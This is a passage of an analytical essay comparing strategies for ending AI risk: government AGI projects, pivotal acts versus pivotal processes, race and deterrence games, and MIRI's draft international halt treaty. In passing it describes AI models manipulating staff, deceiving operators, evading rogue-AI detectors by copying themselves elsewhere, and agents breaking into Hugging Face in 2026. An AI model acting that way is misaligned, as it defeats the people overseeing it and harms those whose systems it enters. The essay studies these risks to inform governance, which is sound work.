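Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has brought AGI development under its direct control, and asks how such a project could be made less dangerous, without arguing for or against it. She cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to protect their models from determined states without government help, so a government project would have an advantage in security. The project could also set one threshold for pausing, without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it.

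Her proposals give safety staff more power than any evaluator now has. A junior technician who suspected imminent danger could have a training run stopped at once through a designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. More senior staff would have to approve longer pauses, and a civilian board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, would make the final decision. Before training a large model, using it internally or giving it new permissions, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. They could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

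Finding the right board members would be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom hadn't heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk, so a distinguished career in AI wouldn't be enough to qualify someone. A president and senators choosing among candidates would face the problem Yudkowsky described, of recognising a mindset they don't share. He thought any new government project would lack that mindset by default.

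The larger gap is that the board could stop an unsafe AI from carrying out a pivotal act, but couldn't stop a president from ordering a safe AI to carry out a terrible one. This is because Hastings-Woodhouse, to avoid concentrating power, limits the board as far as possible to technical safety and leaves strategic uses of AI to the wider government. She wants the project to have a plan for using a decisive advantage without violence and without taking away other countries' sovereignty, but admits that this may be impossible. She also wants it to prepare for a coup by its own members, with emergency shutdowns or military intervention if necessary. That would help against rebels inside the project, but not against abuse by the people who command the military.

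By Yudkowsky's tests, a government would probably do better than a company on security, closure and resources, and worse on command and the common good. Even his "token" grade for the common good excluded a project directly answerable to Trump or Putin. Whether a government would have more *right* than a company to decide is separate from whether it would decide well.

An international project could in principle be the best candidate. Yudkowsky imagined a single global effort with far more computing power than anybody else and ten extra years to work on alignment, but he called this "unrealistic". He thought that no one could create such a project with trustworthy leaders, and that an attempt would only produce another dangerous competitor. He feared that if the project did align an AGI, its probable leaders might use the AGI to cause suffering on an enormous scale.

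Merging ten projects into one would lower the chance of a mistaken act from 40% to 5% in the earlier example, provided the merged project's judgement was no worse than that of each of the ten. But if ten member states each had a veto, there would be the same 40% chance that at least one of them would block a good act. Majority voting would avoid both problems only if states accepted being outvoted on a matter of survival. Countries outside the project might still try to stop it.

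A centralised project that kept to Hastings-Woodhouse's rules might also build AGI much later than its founders intended. She thinks nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models significantly more advanced than today's, so she expects pauses to be necessary. If the United States pauses because of a danger it can't fix, she wants it to tell China, share evidence if possible and seek a treaty. Her project would therefore include a separate team working on ways to verify that other countries had stopped too.

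## Would the work of many actors be safer than one decisive act?

A pivotal act would involve one organisation stopping everyone else, whether that organisation was a company, a government or a global project. In two posts in 2022, Andrew Critch argued against planning for this, especially at the company that builds the first AGI. He agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity is on a dangerous path and must leave it, but he doesn't think a single act should have to achieve this.

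### The step Critch rejects

Critch had heard the same argument for a pivotal act from dozens of people. It has three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI in the end and kill everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to develop the means of destroying the other groups' hardware, and then destroy it.

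He accepts the first step, and in the second he would change only "the group allows" to "the world allows". The argument then fails, because if the world can refuse to allow an unsafe project, the first developer doesn't have to stop it alone.

Critch also suggests how the world might come to refuse. A company close to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first. It can show them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and those people can then help bring in regulation. He thinks companies should contribute advice and infrastructure rather than leave everything to governments, but they don't need to make every decision themselves.

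In 2026, OpenAI's agents gave the world an unplanned demonstration when they broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders responded, as Critch would have expected, but mostly with voluntary measures, so Yudkowsky still has reason to doubt that ordinary politics will move fast enough.

Critch also argues that *intending* to carry out a pivotal act does harm years before the act is possible. A company with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will then be reluctant to work with it. Its staff will also start to distrust one another as the team grows, because a newcomer who voices an ordinary opinion may look like someone who would betray the plan. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the second post, he adds that a chief executive should be nervous about employing people willing to break into other companies for the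 greater good, because they may have their own idea of the greater good and leave with a copy of the AGI on a thumb drive.

If the team did get a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut the project down or defend themselves. Competitors would also hear about the plan, for instance from staff who change jobs, and would fear for their property and even their safety. That fear would give them more reason to get to AGI first.

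Critch doesn't test these predictions against a real case. He wrote in 2022 that the leading AI companies didn't seem to have such intentions, which reassured him but left him without an example.

He still thinks humanity should develop emergency tools for destroying computer hardware quickly, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse without a nuclear explosion. People could use them if an AGI leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely, and they would do less damage than bombs. He objects only to AI companies planning to build these tools, partly because an AGI asked to prescribe or carry out such an attack might be deceiving its operators. But if a government had the tools instead, other governments would still fear how it might use them.

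### A game with two laboratories

A simple game with invented numbers shows how this fear could make AI more dangerous even before anyone attacks. Two laboratories are trying to build the first AGI, and each can be careful or rush. If only one rushes, it wins. Otherwise each has an even chance of winning. The winner's AGI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the winner was careful and a 40% chance if it rushed. Each laboratory values a catastrophe at 0, winning at 1, and losing but continuing its work at 0.8. If the winner shuts the loser down, losing is worth only 0.2.

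Suppose that losers can carry on. If both laboratories are careful, each can expect

0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8) = 0.81.

A laboratory that rushes against a careful rival is certain to win, but its expected value is 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, which is less than it would get by being careful too.

Now suppose that each laboratory expects the winner to shut the loser down. If both are careful, each can expect

0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2) = 0.54.

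Rushing against a careful rival is still worth 0.60, so it is now the better choice, even though neither laboratory has become greedier or less worried about catastrophe.

| A laboratory's choice | Rival's choice | Value if losers carry on | Value if the winner shuts the loser down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Rush | Careful | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Careful | Rush | 0.48 | 0.12 |
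| Rush | Rush | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Under the threat of a shutdown, each laboratory does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and get 0.36 each, when they would get 0.54 each if both were careful. The risk of catastrophe rises from 10% to 40%.

Without the threat, a laboratory should still rush if it is sure its rival will. But being careful is the better choice if it thinks there is more than about a 22% chance that its rival will be careful too.

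The result depends on how bad it is to lose. With these risks, being careful is still the best response to a careful rival as long as losing is worth more than one third as much as winning. The value of losing might stay above that level if the winner credibly promised to share the benefits with the laboratories it shut down, or if everyone had agreed on the shutdown in advance. Critch's argument is therefore strongest against a plan to shut rivals down by force and leave them with little.

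The game's largest omission is that a loser who carries on may later build an AGI that destroys the world, which is the reason for a pivotal act. Let *d* be the chance that this happens. If both laboratories are careful and the loser carries on, the world survives with probability 0.9 × (1 − *d*). If the threat makes both rush and the winner then shuts the loser down, that probability is 0.6. The threat therefore lowers the chance of survival only if *d* is below one third.

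Yudkowsky thinks *d* is close to 1, because he expects rivals to catch up quickly and doesn't expect anyone else to stop them. Critch agrees that *d* would be high if the world did nothing, but hopes that many institutions can bring it down.

The game also assumes that both laboratories judge the risk correctly. If they believed that rushing raised the risk to only 15%, rushing against a careful rival would seem to be worth 0.85, and they would rush even without the threat. In reality there are also more than two developers, and an intention can frighten rivals only if they know about it.

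### The AI immune system

Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions share the work. His example is an "AI immune system" that would make the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, much more secure and use a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters to physically disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One company could impose all of this on the world, or some states and companies could design the emitters while others built them or installed them in their own territory. Critch admits that the system would need many more details and improvements to make the world safe, but asks readers to assume that it would work so that he can compare the two ways of creating it.

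He thinks the distributed route is safer because it changes the world piece by piece rather than all at once. He also expects it to be easier in some ways, since nobody has to recruit people who think like villains or alarm everyone with a plan to change the world alone. It would still require solving many coordination problems, and he doesn't predict that humanity will succeed.

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no AI is both weak enough to be harmless and strong enough to stop every other AGI. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody has to align a dangerous AI well enough to use it, while Critch thinks nobody should ask one AI, or one institution, to do the whole job.

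Yudkowsky replied under the post that the immune system sounds less frightening only because its description is vague. He asked what "way more secure" meant, who would run the emitters and how they would monitor every computer in the world. He also asked what violence they would use against countries that refused, and whether drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. He wrote that he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his example to be frank about how scary such things are.

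Other readers found more problems when they took the details literally. One reader who knew about computer security thought that a non-nuclear pulse device still needs a chemical warhead, so the network would in effect fire missiles at computers. A false alarm would launch a missile, possibly from the United States into China or Russia.

The same reader argued that some machines are practically impossible to hack because they run fixed code, have very little contact with the outside, and use several separate computers that check one another. But another reader pointed out that a detector of rogue AIs could hardly be like that, because it has to take in large amounts of data from unsafe machines, and people have to keep updating its software. A rogue AI could delay the alarm, without needing to destroy the detector, until it had copied itself to computers that the emitters couldn't reach.

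Yudkowsky is right that dividing the work doesn't remove the coercion. Each state would have to force its own companies to accept monitoring, and the participants would have to do something about countries that stayed out. But it isn't obvious that the emitters would need a "global dictatorship" to run them, as he assumes. National regulators enforce common rules for airliners without a world government. The comparison is imperfect, though, because unlike unsafe airliners, which mostly endanger their passengers, an unaligned AGI built in one country would endanger everyone.

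The main advantage of a pivotal process is that its participants can refuse. A state that thinks the emitters are a cover for conquest can keep them out of its territory, so no single over-optimistic group can impose them. The power to refuse protects people from abuse, but it also lets one reckless state block a measure that everyone needs.

A reader of Critch's first post described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement wouldn't need anybody's agreement, and someone who already ruled the world wouldn't need better technology. A realistic plan needs some of both, and a pivotal process relies less on the AI and more on diplomacy than a pivotal act does.

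### Many layers of protection

In a comment under Raemon's post, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit described the many layers of protection in a nuclear power plant. He accepts that heroes can matter. He wrote that an armed team that seized the control room at Chernobyl and shut the reactor down safely would clearly have prevented the disaster. But he expects AI, like a power plant, to get most of its safety from layers that stop one failure from causing the next.

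Kulveit recommends looking for forces that push AI developers in a safer direction, such as profit, professional culture or a useful mathematical theory. He expects developers to want some parts of alignment anyway, partly because aligned systems tend to work better. He doesn't claim that this would be enough to make AI safe.

Layered safeguards can be very effective. If five safeguards each miss half of all dangerous failures, and do so independently, all five miss the same failure only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But an AI that is trying to escape might look for a route through all five at once, in which case their misses wouldn't be independent. The layers also protect only the projects that have them, so if nine developers have all five and a tenth has none, the tenth can still destroy the world.

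Rob Bensinger objected more generally that a rule such as "complex systems rarely become safe through heroic acts" gives no warning when somebody meets an exception. AGI is an invention, so at some point it goes from not working to working, and it may then be so powerful that people have to respond quickly. Kulveit suspected that Bensinger and others at MIRI lean towards arguments about sudden change because they already expect it. Bensinger denied this. He said his view came from how much different sciences have in common, which means that an AI able to do one well could probably learn the others.

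Kulveit guessed that deliberate pivotal acts, as people on LessWrong usually imagine them, had a 2% to 5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger held the opposite view and gave pivotal processes about the same chance of being what saves humanity, if anything does. He wanted people to discuss both openly. He argued that even someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that a pivotal act will be necessary shouldn't make the idea harder to talk about, because that would leave humanity less prepared if one is needed.

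This is a good reason to discuss pivotal acts in public, but a weaker reason for an AI company to keep one as an option, because in the two-laboratory game the threat does harm even if nobody carries it out.

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their own views on Yudkowsky's list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, published in August 2022. They agreed that somebody has to end the acute risk period. But the claim that this requires a pivotal act was among those they disagreed with most, because they took "pivotal act" to mean a sudden action by a few people on their own. One thought a strategy that people could understand, on a human timescale, would probably be enough. Another thought people could end the danger without an AGI.

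A third researcher rejected the idea that a tiny group is responsible for saving the world. The researcher argued that a tiny group wants to build an extremely ambitious and dangerous AGI, while the vast majority of people would support building many more limited systems. On this view, an AI would be more useful for explaining the risks or improving regulation than for overpowering anyone. If the researcher is right about public opinion, the people who want to stop dangerous AI could have most of the world on their side, though a majority can still lose to a small group that moves faster.

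The eight disagreed more about whether cooperation would work. One thought a worldwide agreement not to build AGI would be very difficult. But he or she thought Western AI companies could cooperate, and that this might be enough to end the danger or buy time. Some thought narrow AI could help people cooperate, while another agreed with Yudkowsky that building weak systems doesn't end the risk period. The team also wanted to know whether AI will become useful for alignment and cooperation before it becomes capable of advanced deception. If deception comes first, governments will find it much harder to trust AI's help when they need it.

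Eight colleagues are a small sample, and people who work for a leading developer may find it easier to believe that nobody needs to shut developers down. Their disagreement with Yudkowsky is still useful evidence that someone can accept much of his argument about the danger but reject his conclusion about who has to act.

### Do states have to race?

Governments face a similar choice to the two laboratories, but theirs also involves military force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, challenge the view that a country should race to build AGI before a rival does. Supporters of this view usually expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.

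On this view, the choice is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer to hold back together.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the numbers in three steps, and stress that only their order matters:

- They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Solving alignment would deal directly with only one of these, a takeover by misaligned AI. A government could still misuse an aligned AGI, for example, or start a war to stop a rival from getting one.
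- They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not dominate anyone. Rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres, and a small lead in AI might not bring a large military advantage.
- They raise the value of holding back together from 3 to 5, because cooperation could reduce the risks of AI and of war.

The result is a stag hunt, a game in which both sides do best by cooperating, as long as each trusts the other to do the same. The reverse happened with the two laboratories, where the threat of a shutdown turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

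The third change matters most because only then does a country do better by holding back when its rival does too. After the first, racing is still better whatever the rival does. After the second, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 either way, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. The third change depends on countries being able to cooperate well enough to gain from it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that judging how likely this is lies outside the scope of their paper. They point out that rivals cooperated during the Cold War, and they think countries would need ways to verify and enforce an agreement.

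They argue that racing would leave less time to use AI for alignment research. If racing doubles the speed of development, a stronger generation of AI replaces each one in half the time. People can then do less safety work with each generation, and will probably know less when the next one arrives. A race also makes safety tests less useful, because a developer that can't risk stopping gains little from learning that its model is dangerous.

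In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think a true race to AGI had begun. Governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open for others to use. A country that started racing might therefore cause the race it feared.

If people can race by mistake, less of this argument is needed. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that many groups are building AI as fast as they can, but denies that this shows speed is in their interest. She writes that if a town's only prizes are for checkers, chess champions can play each other as hard as they like without making it a chess tournament. People use the idea of a race to justify imposing huge risks on others and giving up on coordination, but both justifications require that racing be in the racers' interest.

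She instead pictures cities dragging wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing its neighbours do this doesn't show a city that it should bring in the biggest horse.

In the two-laboratory game, if a rival is certain to rush, rushing too is worth 0.54 and care is worth 0.48. These values assume that the risk is 40% whether one laboratory rushes or both do. If the risk rose above about 47% when both rushed, a laboratory would do better to stay careful and let its rival win. Grace doesn't show that the real risks are that high. A rival who races by mistake is just as dangerous as one who races for good reasons, but a mistake is easier to correct because nobody has to change the rival's interests first.

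### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain one another with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would sabotage any AI project that seemed likely to give a rival total dominance. It might secretly damage a training run, launch a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. If every major power expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. The paper calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes it, a state limits AI development at home and uses the threat of sabotage to make rivals do the same.

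This is a serious problem for any government that plans a pivotal act, because its rivals would have no reliable way to tell an AI meant to protect everyone from one meant to rule them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that Russia, for example, wouldn't trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. The government would have to finish and use its AI before anyone else interfered, so it would face the same pressure to rush as Critch's imagined company.

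Hendrycks and Khoja respond to several critics. One is Wildeford, who they say doubts in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that either the United States or China could get far enough ahead to dominate, since their AI is probably only months apart. They answer that a small lead could grow very quickly once AIs do all the research needed to build their successors, and they want states to treat this fully automated research as a line that no rival may cross. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's response, warned that the step from there to superintelligence might take days or weeks, leaving no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most projections, it would take months to years.

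Iskander Rehman and colleagues, of the research organisation RAND, questioned whether the threat would deter anyone at all. A state that gives in loses its project, and a state that refuses and suffers an attack also loses its project, so it might as well try. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage succeeds, *G* the gain from finishing the project, and *c* whatever the attack costs the state beyond the project itself. Compared with giving up, trying is worth

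(1 − *s*) × *G* − *s* × *c*.

If *c* is zero, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If sabotage works 90% of the time, *c* has to be more than a ninth of *G* to deter the state, which is still a large loss because *G* is the value of world dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would set a state back enough to deter it from seeking dominance. The state would have to spend heavily on defending its data centres, which would slow its research, and its rivals could respond with increasingly severe attacks. They also argue that sabotage is useful even if it deters no one, because it slows a bid for dominance and makes the most dangerous methods less attractive. This is reasonable, but increasingly severe attacks could also start a war.

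Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, worries that states can't observe each other's AI projects well enough and that a sudden advance could take them by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes with any contest for superintelligence and that their proposals would reduce it. They want governments to talk about which activities they would punish, respond in small steps at first, and give one another ways to inspect data centres.

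Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about whether deterrence would be safer than racing. Deterrence could slow a race and give people more time, but it works only if the main governments already believe that their rivals will act on the threat. If data centres become hard to damage secretly or by cyberattack, missiles will be the only threat left. A government might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous model there. But racing would also make nuclear war more likely.

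They also expect the protection to be temporary, because destroying large data centres wouldn't stop people from inventing better algorithms and chips. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope for only some years of deterrence before states move to a more stable system with verification. If that system came too late, developers might be able to train dangerous models on many smaller, scattered sets of computers, and a state that wanted to stop the training would have to find every set.

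## Could an international halt replace it?

MIRI wants governments to set up a verification system as soon as possible, rather than wait for deterrence to lead to one, and use it to halt the development of more capable general AI. If the halt held, it would end the acute risk period without anyone having to build a powerful AI.

### Why MIRI turned to governments

Until 2023, MIRI had much more hope in a pivotal act, using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI, than in an international halt, which it thought would be obviously difficult to agree on and enforce. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) explained that it had since become less hopeful about alignment and more hopeful about politics.

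MIRI's own research had largely failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI within nine years. Meanwhile, people outside the field were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum on AI, Chuck Schumer opened it by asking attendees how likely they thought doomsday was.

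MIRI now wants the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it out of careless or malicious hands. If governments aren't ready to do that, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later. It wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

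Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the change in a comment on the update. She thought MIRI was better suited to medium- and long-term research, and she doubted that regulation would achieve much in the next one to three years. A reader objected that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried their own original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that nobody could solve the problem within ten years. This is a fair point about alignment but a weak argument against a halt, because people would still need to gain time if alignment took ten years and AGI arrived in nine.

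Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction, whoever built it. A pivotal act requires at least one team that can align an AI well enough to use it. If no team can, a careful developer's lead doesn't help, and governments have to stop careful developers as well as reckless ones.

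### The draft agreement

In November 2025, four members of MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They accept that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it. They think a 10% chance of extinction is reason enough to sign, so governments don't need to share MIRI's near-certainty of disaster.

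The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The United States and China would therefore form an executive council, which could later admit other members. The council would decide by consensus and oversee a technical body that runs the agreement from day to day.

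**Limits on training.** The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that a computer performs.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Developers need no approval. |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers hand over their code and data for review beforehand and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. |
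| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Governments ban the run. The technical body can make exceptions, for instance for medicine or self-driving cars. |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Governments ban the run, with the same exceptions. |

The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is deliberately lower than what leading developers had already used to train models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. People could keep using these models. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but they limit training compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

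Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, into declared facilities. It would also have to give the technical body a list of these chips and update it at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. At a realistic speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with an undeclared set just under the limit could do small training runs, but a banned one would be impractically slow.

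Governments can easily find a data centre with 100,000 such chips, and probably one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them.

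**Monitoring of use.** Inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use would show what the declared chips are doing. Training a model with 2025 methods requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so inspectors could also require slow cables. If they couldn't tell whether a facility was following the rules, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

The draft restricts research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training AI across many scattered computers and on designing better AI chips. Researchers could still work on specific applications, such as diagnosing diseases. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

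**Verification.** The United States and China would each run their own checks, using satellites, intelligence services and the technical body's data. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. The council could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if all its members agreed, so as the draft stands, either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other country still wouldn't know what was at the site.

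Members of the agreement couldn't sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside it. If an outside country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. An article on "protective actions" would also let them go further and act pre-emptively in self-defence. They wouldn't have to prove what the country intended, because the draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

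Scher and colleagues leave open the details of when a halt should end. They suggest waiting until alignment researchers have spent years solving related problems and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, cautious project under worldwide monitoring. Meeting these conditions might take decades.

### How a limit on computing wears out

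Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *k* each year, after *t* years a run at the legal limit achieves as much as a run *k*ᵗ times larger would have at the start. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of *k* = 3. After five years, the limit would be 3⁵ = 243 times too loose. A legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then achieve as much as a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have at the start.

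The time it takes for a limit to become *L* times too loose is

*t* = ln *L* / ln *k*.

If research restrictions reduced *k* to 1.3, reaching the same 243-fold looseness would take about 21 years instead of five. The table also shows how long it would be before a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, could match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Looseness after 5 years | Time until the limit is 243 times too loose | Time until an unmonitored run matches one at the ban threshold |
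|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3,125 times | 3.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 3-fold | 243 times | 5 years | 4.2 years |
| 2-fold | 32 times | 7.9 years | 6.6 years |
| 1.3-fold | 3.7 times | 20.9 years | 17.6 years |

The technical body could lower the limits each year to make up for this, but it would then have to find ever smaller groups of chips. To keep pace with a threefold annual fall, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop below one H100 within three years. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try. With a 1.3-fold annual fall, the limit would stay above one H100 for more than ten years.

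Limits on training alone would not slow software progress, which is half of the problem Yudkowsky described in *AGI Ruin*. The draft therefore also restricts research, although Scher and colleagues call that "normally a bad idea".

These rates are uncertain. The threefold figure is an average, and progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. If *k* were 1.3, one leaked idea of that size would use up about seven and a half years of the halt. The average also comes from a period when developers could run ever larger experiments. A halt might slow progress by preventing such experiments, even before it restricted any research, while AI that can do research might speed progress up.

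The 1.3 is purely illustrative, since no one has tried to suppress a field like this. Scher and colleagues have some grounds for optimism. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that at most a few hundred people are critical to the leading models. Most researchers want a legal job, so governments could begin by restricting what journals publish and what funders support. But millions of people know the basics of AI, and a small group with ordinary computers and a different approach might escape notice. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would fail if an approach that needs far less computing succeeded.

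### A halt or an AI-enabled act?

| | AI-enabled pivotal act | International halt |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | It might take days or months once somebody has the AI, but nobody has it yet. | Negotiations could take years. Countries would then have 120 days to register their chips. |
| Consent | The group that controls the AI decides. | Governments decide, and the United States and China have the most say. |
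| Coercion | The group overpowers all its rivals, perhaps without warning. | Governments use their laws at home, and sanctions or force against countries that refuse. |
| Duration | It lasts as long as somebody keeps enforcing it. | It lasts until better algorithms, a secret project or a change of government ends it. |
| Reliance on unproven AI | The act fails, perhaps fatally, if the AI isn't aligned. | The halt doesn't depend on any new AI. |

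The halt does best on the last row. If it fails, the world is still in danger but has lost less than if a misaligned AI had attempted a pivotal act. Governments can also correct a bad treaty, a chance people may not get with a dangerous AI.

An international halt's advantage on coercion is smaller than it looks, because the draft's protective actions could include attacks on a country that never agreed to it. But the draft's rules are public, so a government could avoid an attack by staying under the limits. A company's rivals would have no such warning of a secret pivotal act, which is why Critch expects the mere intention to carry one out to frighten them.

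Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make a similar comparison for states. One of their scenarios is a US national project that races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development everywhere, which would amount to a pivotal act by a government. They rate four risks:

| Risk | Off switch and halt | US national project |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control of AI | Low | High |
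| Misuse | Low | Low |
| War | Low | High |
| Permanent bad government or values | Medium | High |

Barnett and Scher, who made these judgements, favour a halt, and they compare the plans as if governments had managed to carry out each one. They also describe the halt as difficult to implement and not a complete strategy, because somebody still has to decide what happens afterwards. Their rating for war seems too low. It could be right for a halt that every major power supports, but not for one that the coalition has to impose on a nuclear-armed state.

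The two plans also conflict. A developer that wants to carry out a pivotal act has to keep building more powerful AI, which a halt forbids. If careful developers stop and the halt later breaks down, whoever cheated may be in the lead. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept that risk because they don't think a careful developer could align its AI anyway. Someone who thinks such a developer has a reasonable chance of doing so should worry more about the risk.

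### Could a halt last long enough?

Even with restrictions on research, a halt would have to last a long time. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is one of the draft's main models, and most people credit it with limiting the number of nuclear powers. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. The world has survived these failures, but a single failure might end a halt on superintelligence.

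Suppose that a halt has the same chance *q* of breaking down each year. The chance that it lasts *t* years is

(1 − *q*)ᵗ.

If *q* is 2%, the halt has about a 90% chance of lasting five years and a 67% chance of lasting twenty. If *q* is 5%, the figures are 77% and 36%. For a 90% chance of lasting twenty years, *q* would have to be about 0.5%. In practice, *q* would probably rise over time as training became cheaper and governments that had seen no disaster lost interest.

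The draft also leaves the chips intact, so a country that quit could start training soon afterwards, perhaps before anyone could stop it. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips because this lets people keep using the AI they have, and they think close monitoring would be enough. Governments that really believed there was a 10% chance of extinction might prefer to destroy the chips and factories.

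They reply that a halt can be useful without lasting for decades. They think even five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. They say governments should prepare for a long halt because they can always end it early, but can't easily start one once chips have spread and somebody has trained a dangerous model. If leaders believed a secret project was about to succeed, they would have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence first.

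How long the halt must last also depends on what people do with the time. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think people should attempt alignment at humanity's present intelligence, so they would use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced people. If the computing needed fell threefold each year, training limits would become very loose long before any enhanced children had grown up. If it fell 1.3-fold each year, there might be just enough time for the first of them. MIRI's plan therefore depends on untested research restrictions, or on uploading people much sooner than most experts would expect.

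A halt of five or ten years looks achievable for governments that really want one, since they can find large data centres and control the supply of new chips. A halt of twenty years or more is much less certain. A halt could therefore plausibly replace the first stage of a pivotal act, but alignment researchers would still have to finish their work before it ended.

Waiting also makes the agreement harder to enforce. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they judged that existing models couldn't obviously do much to help create superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to watch for new training. If a model can do a large part of the research, inspectors would also have to check what people use it for. Scher and colleagues warn that this would be harder, more expensive and perhaps impossible.

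### Where governments and developers stand in late 2026

The US president opposes an international halt. In November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's name for AI in general. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he called the technology almost completely good, but said it had some bad elements that people have to watch.

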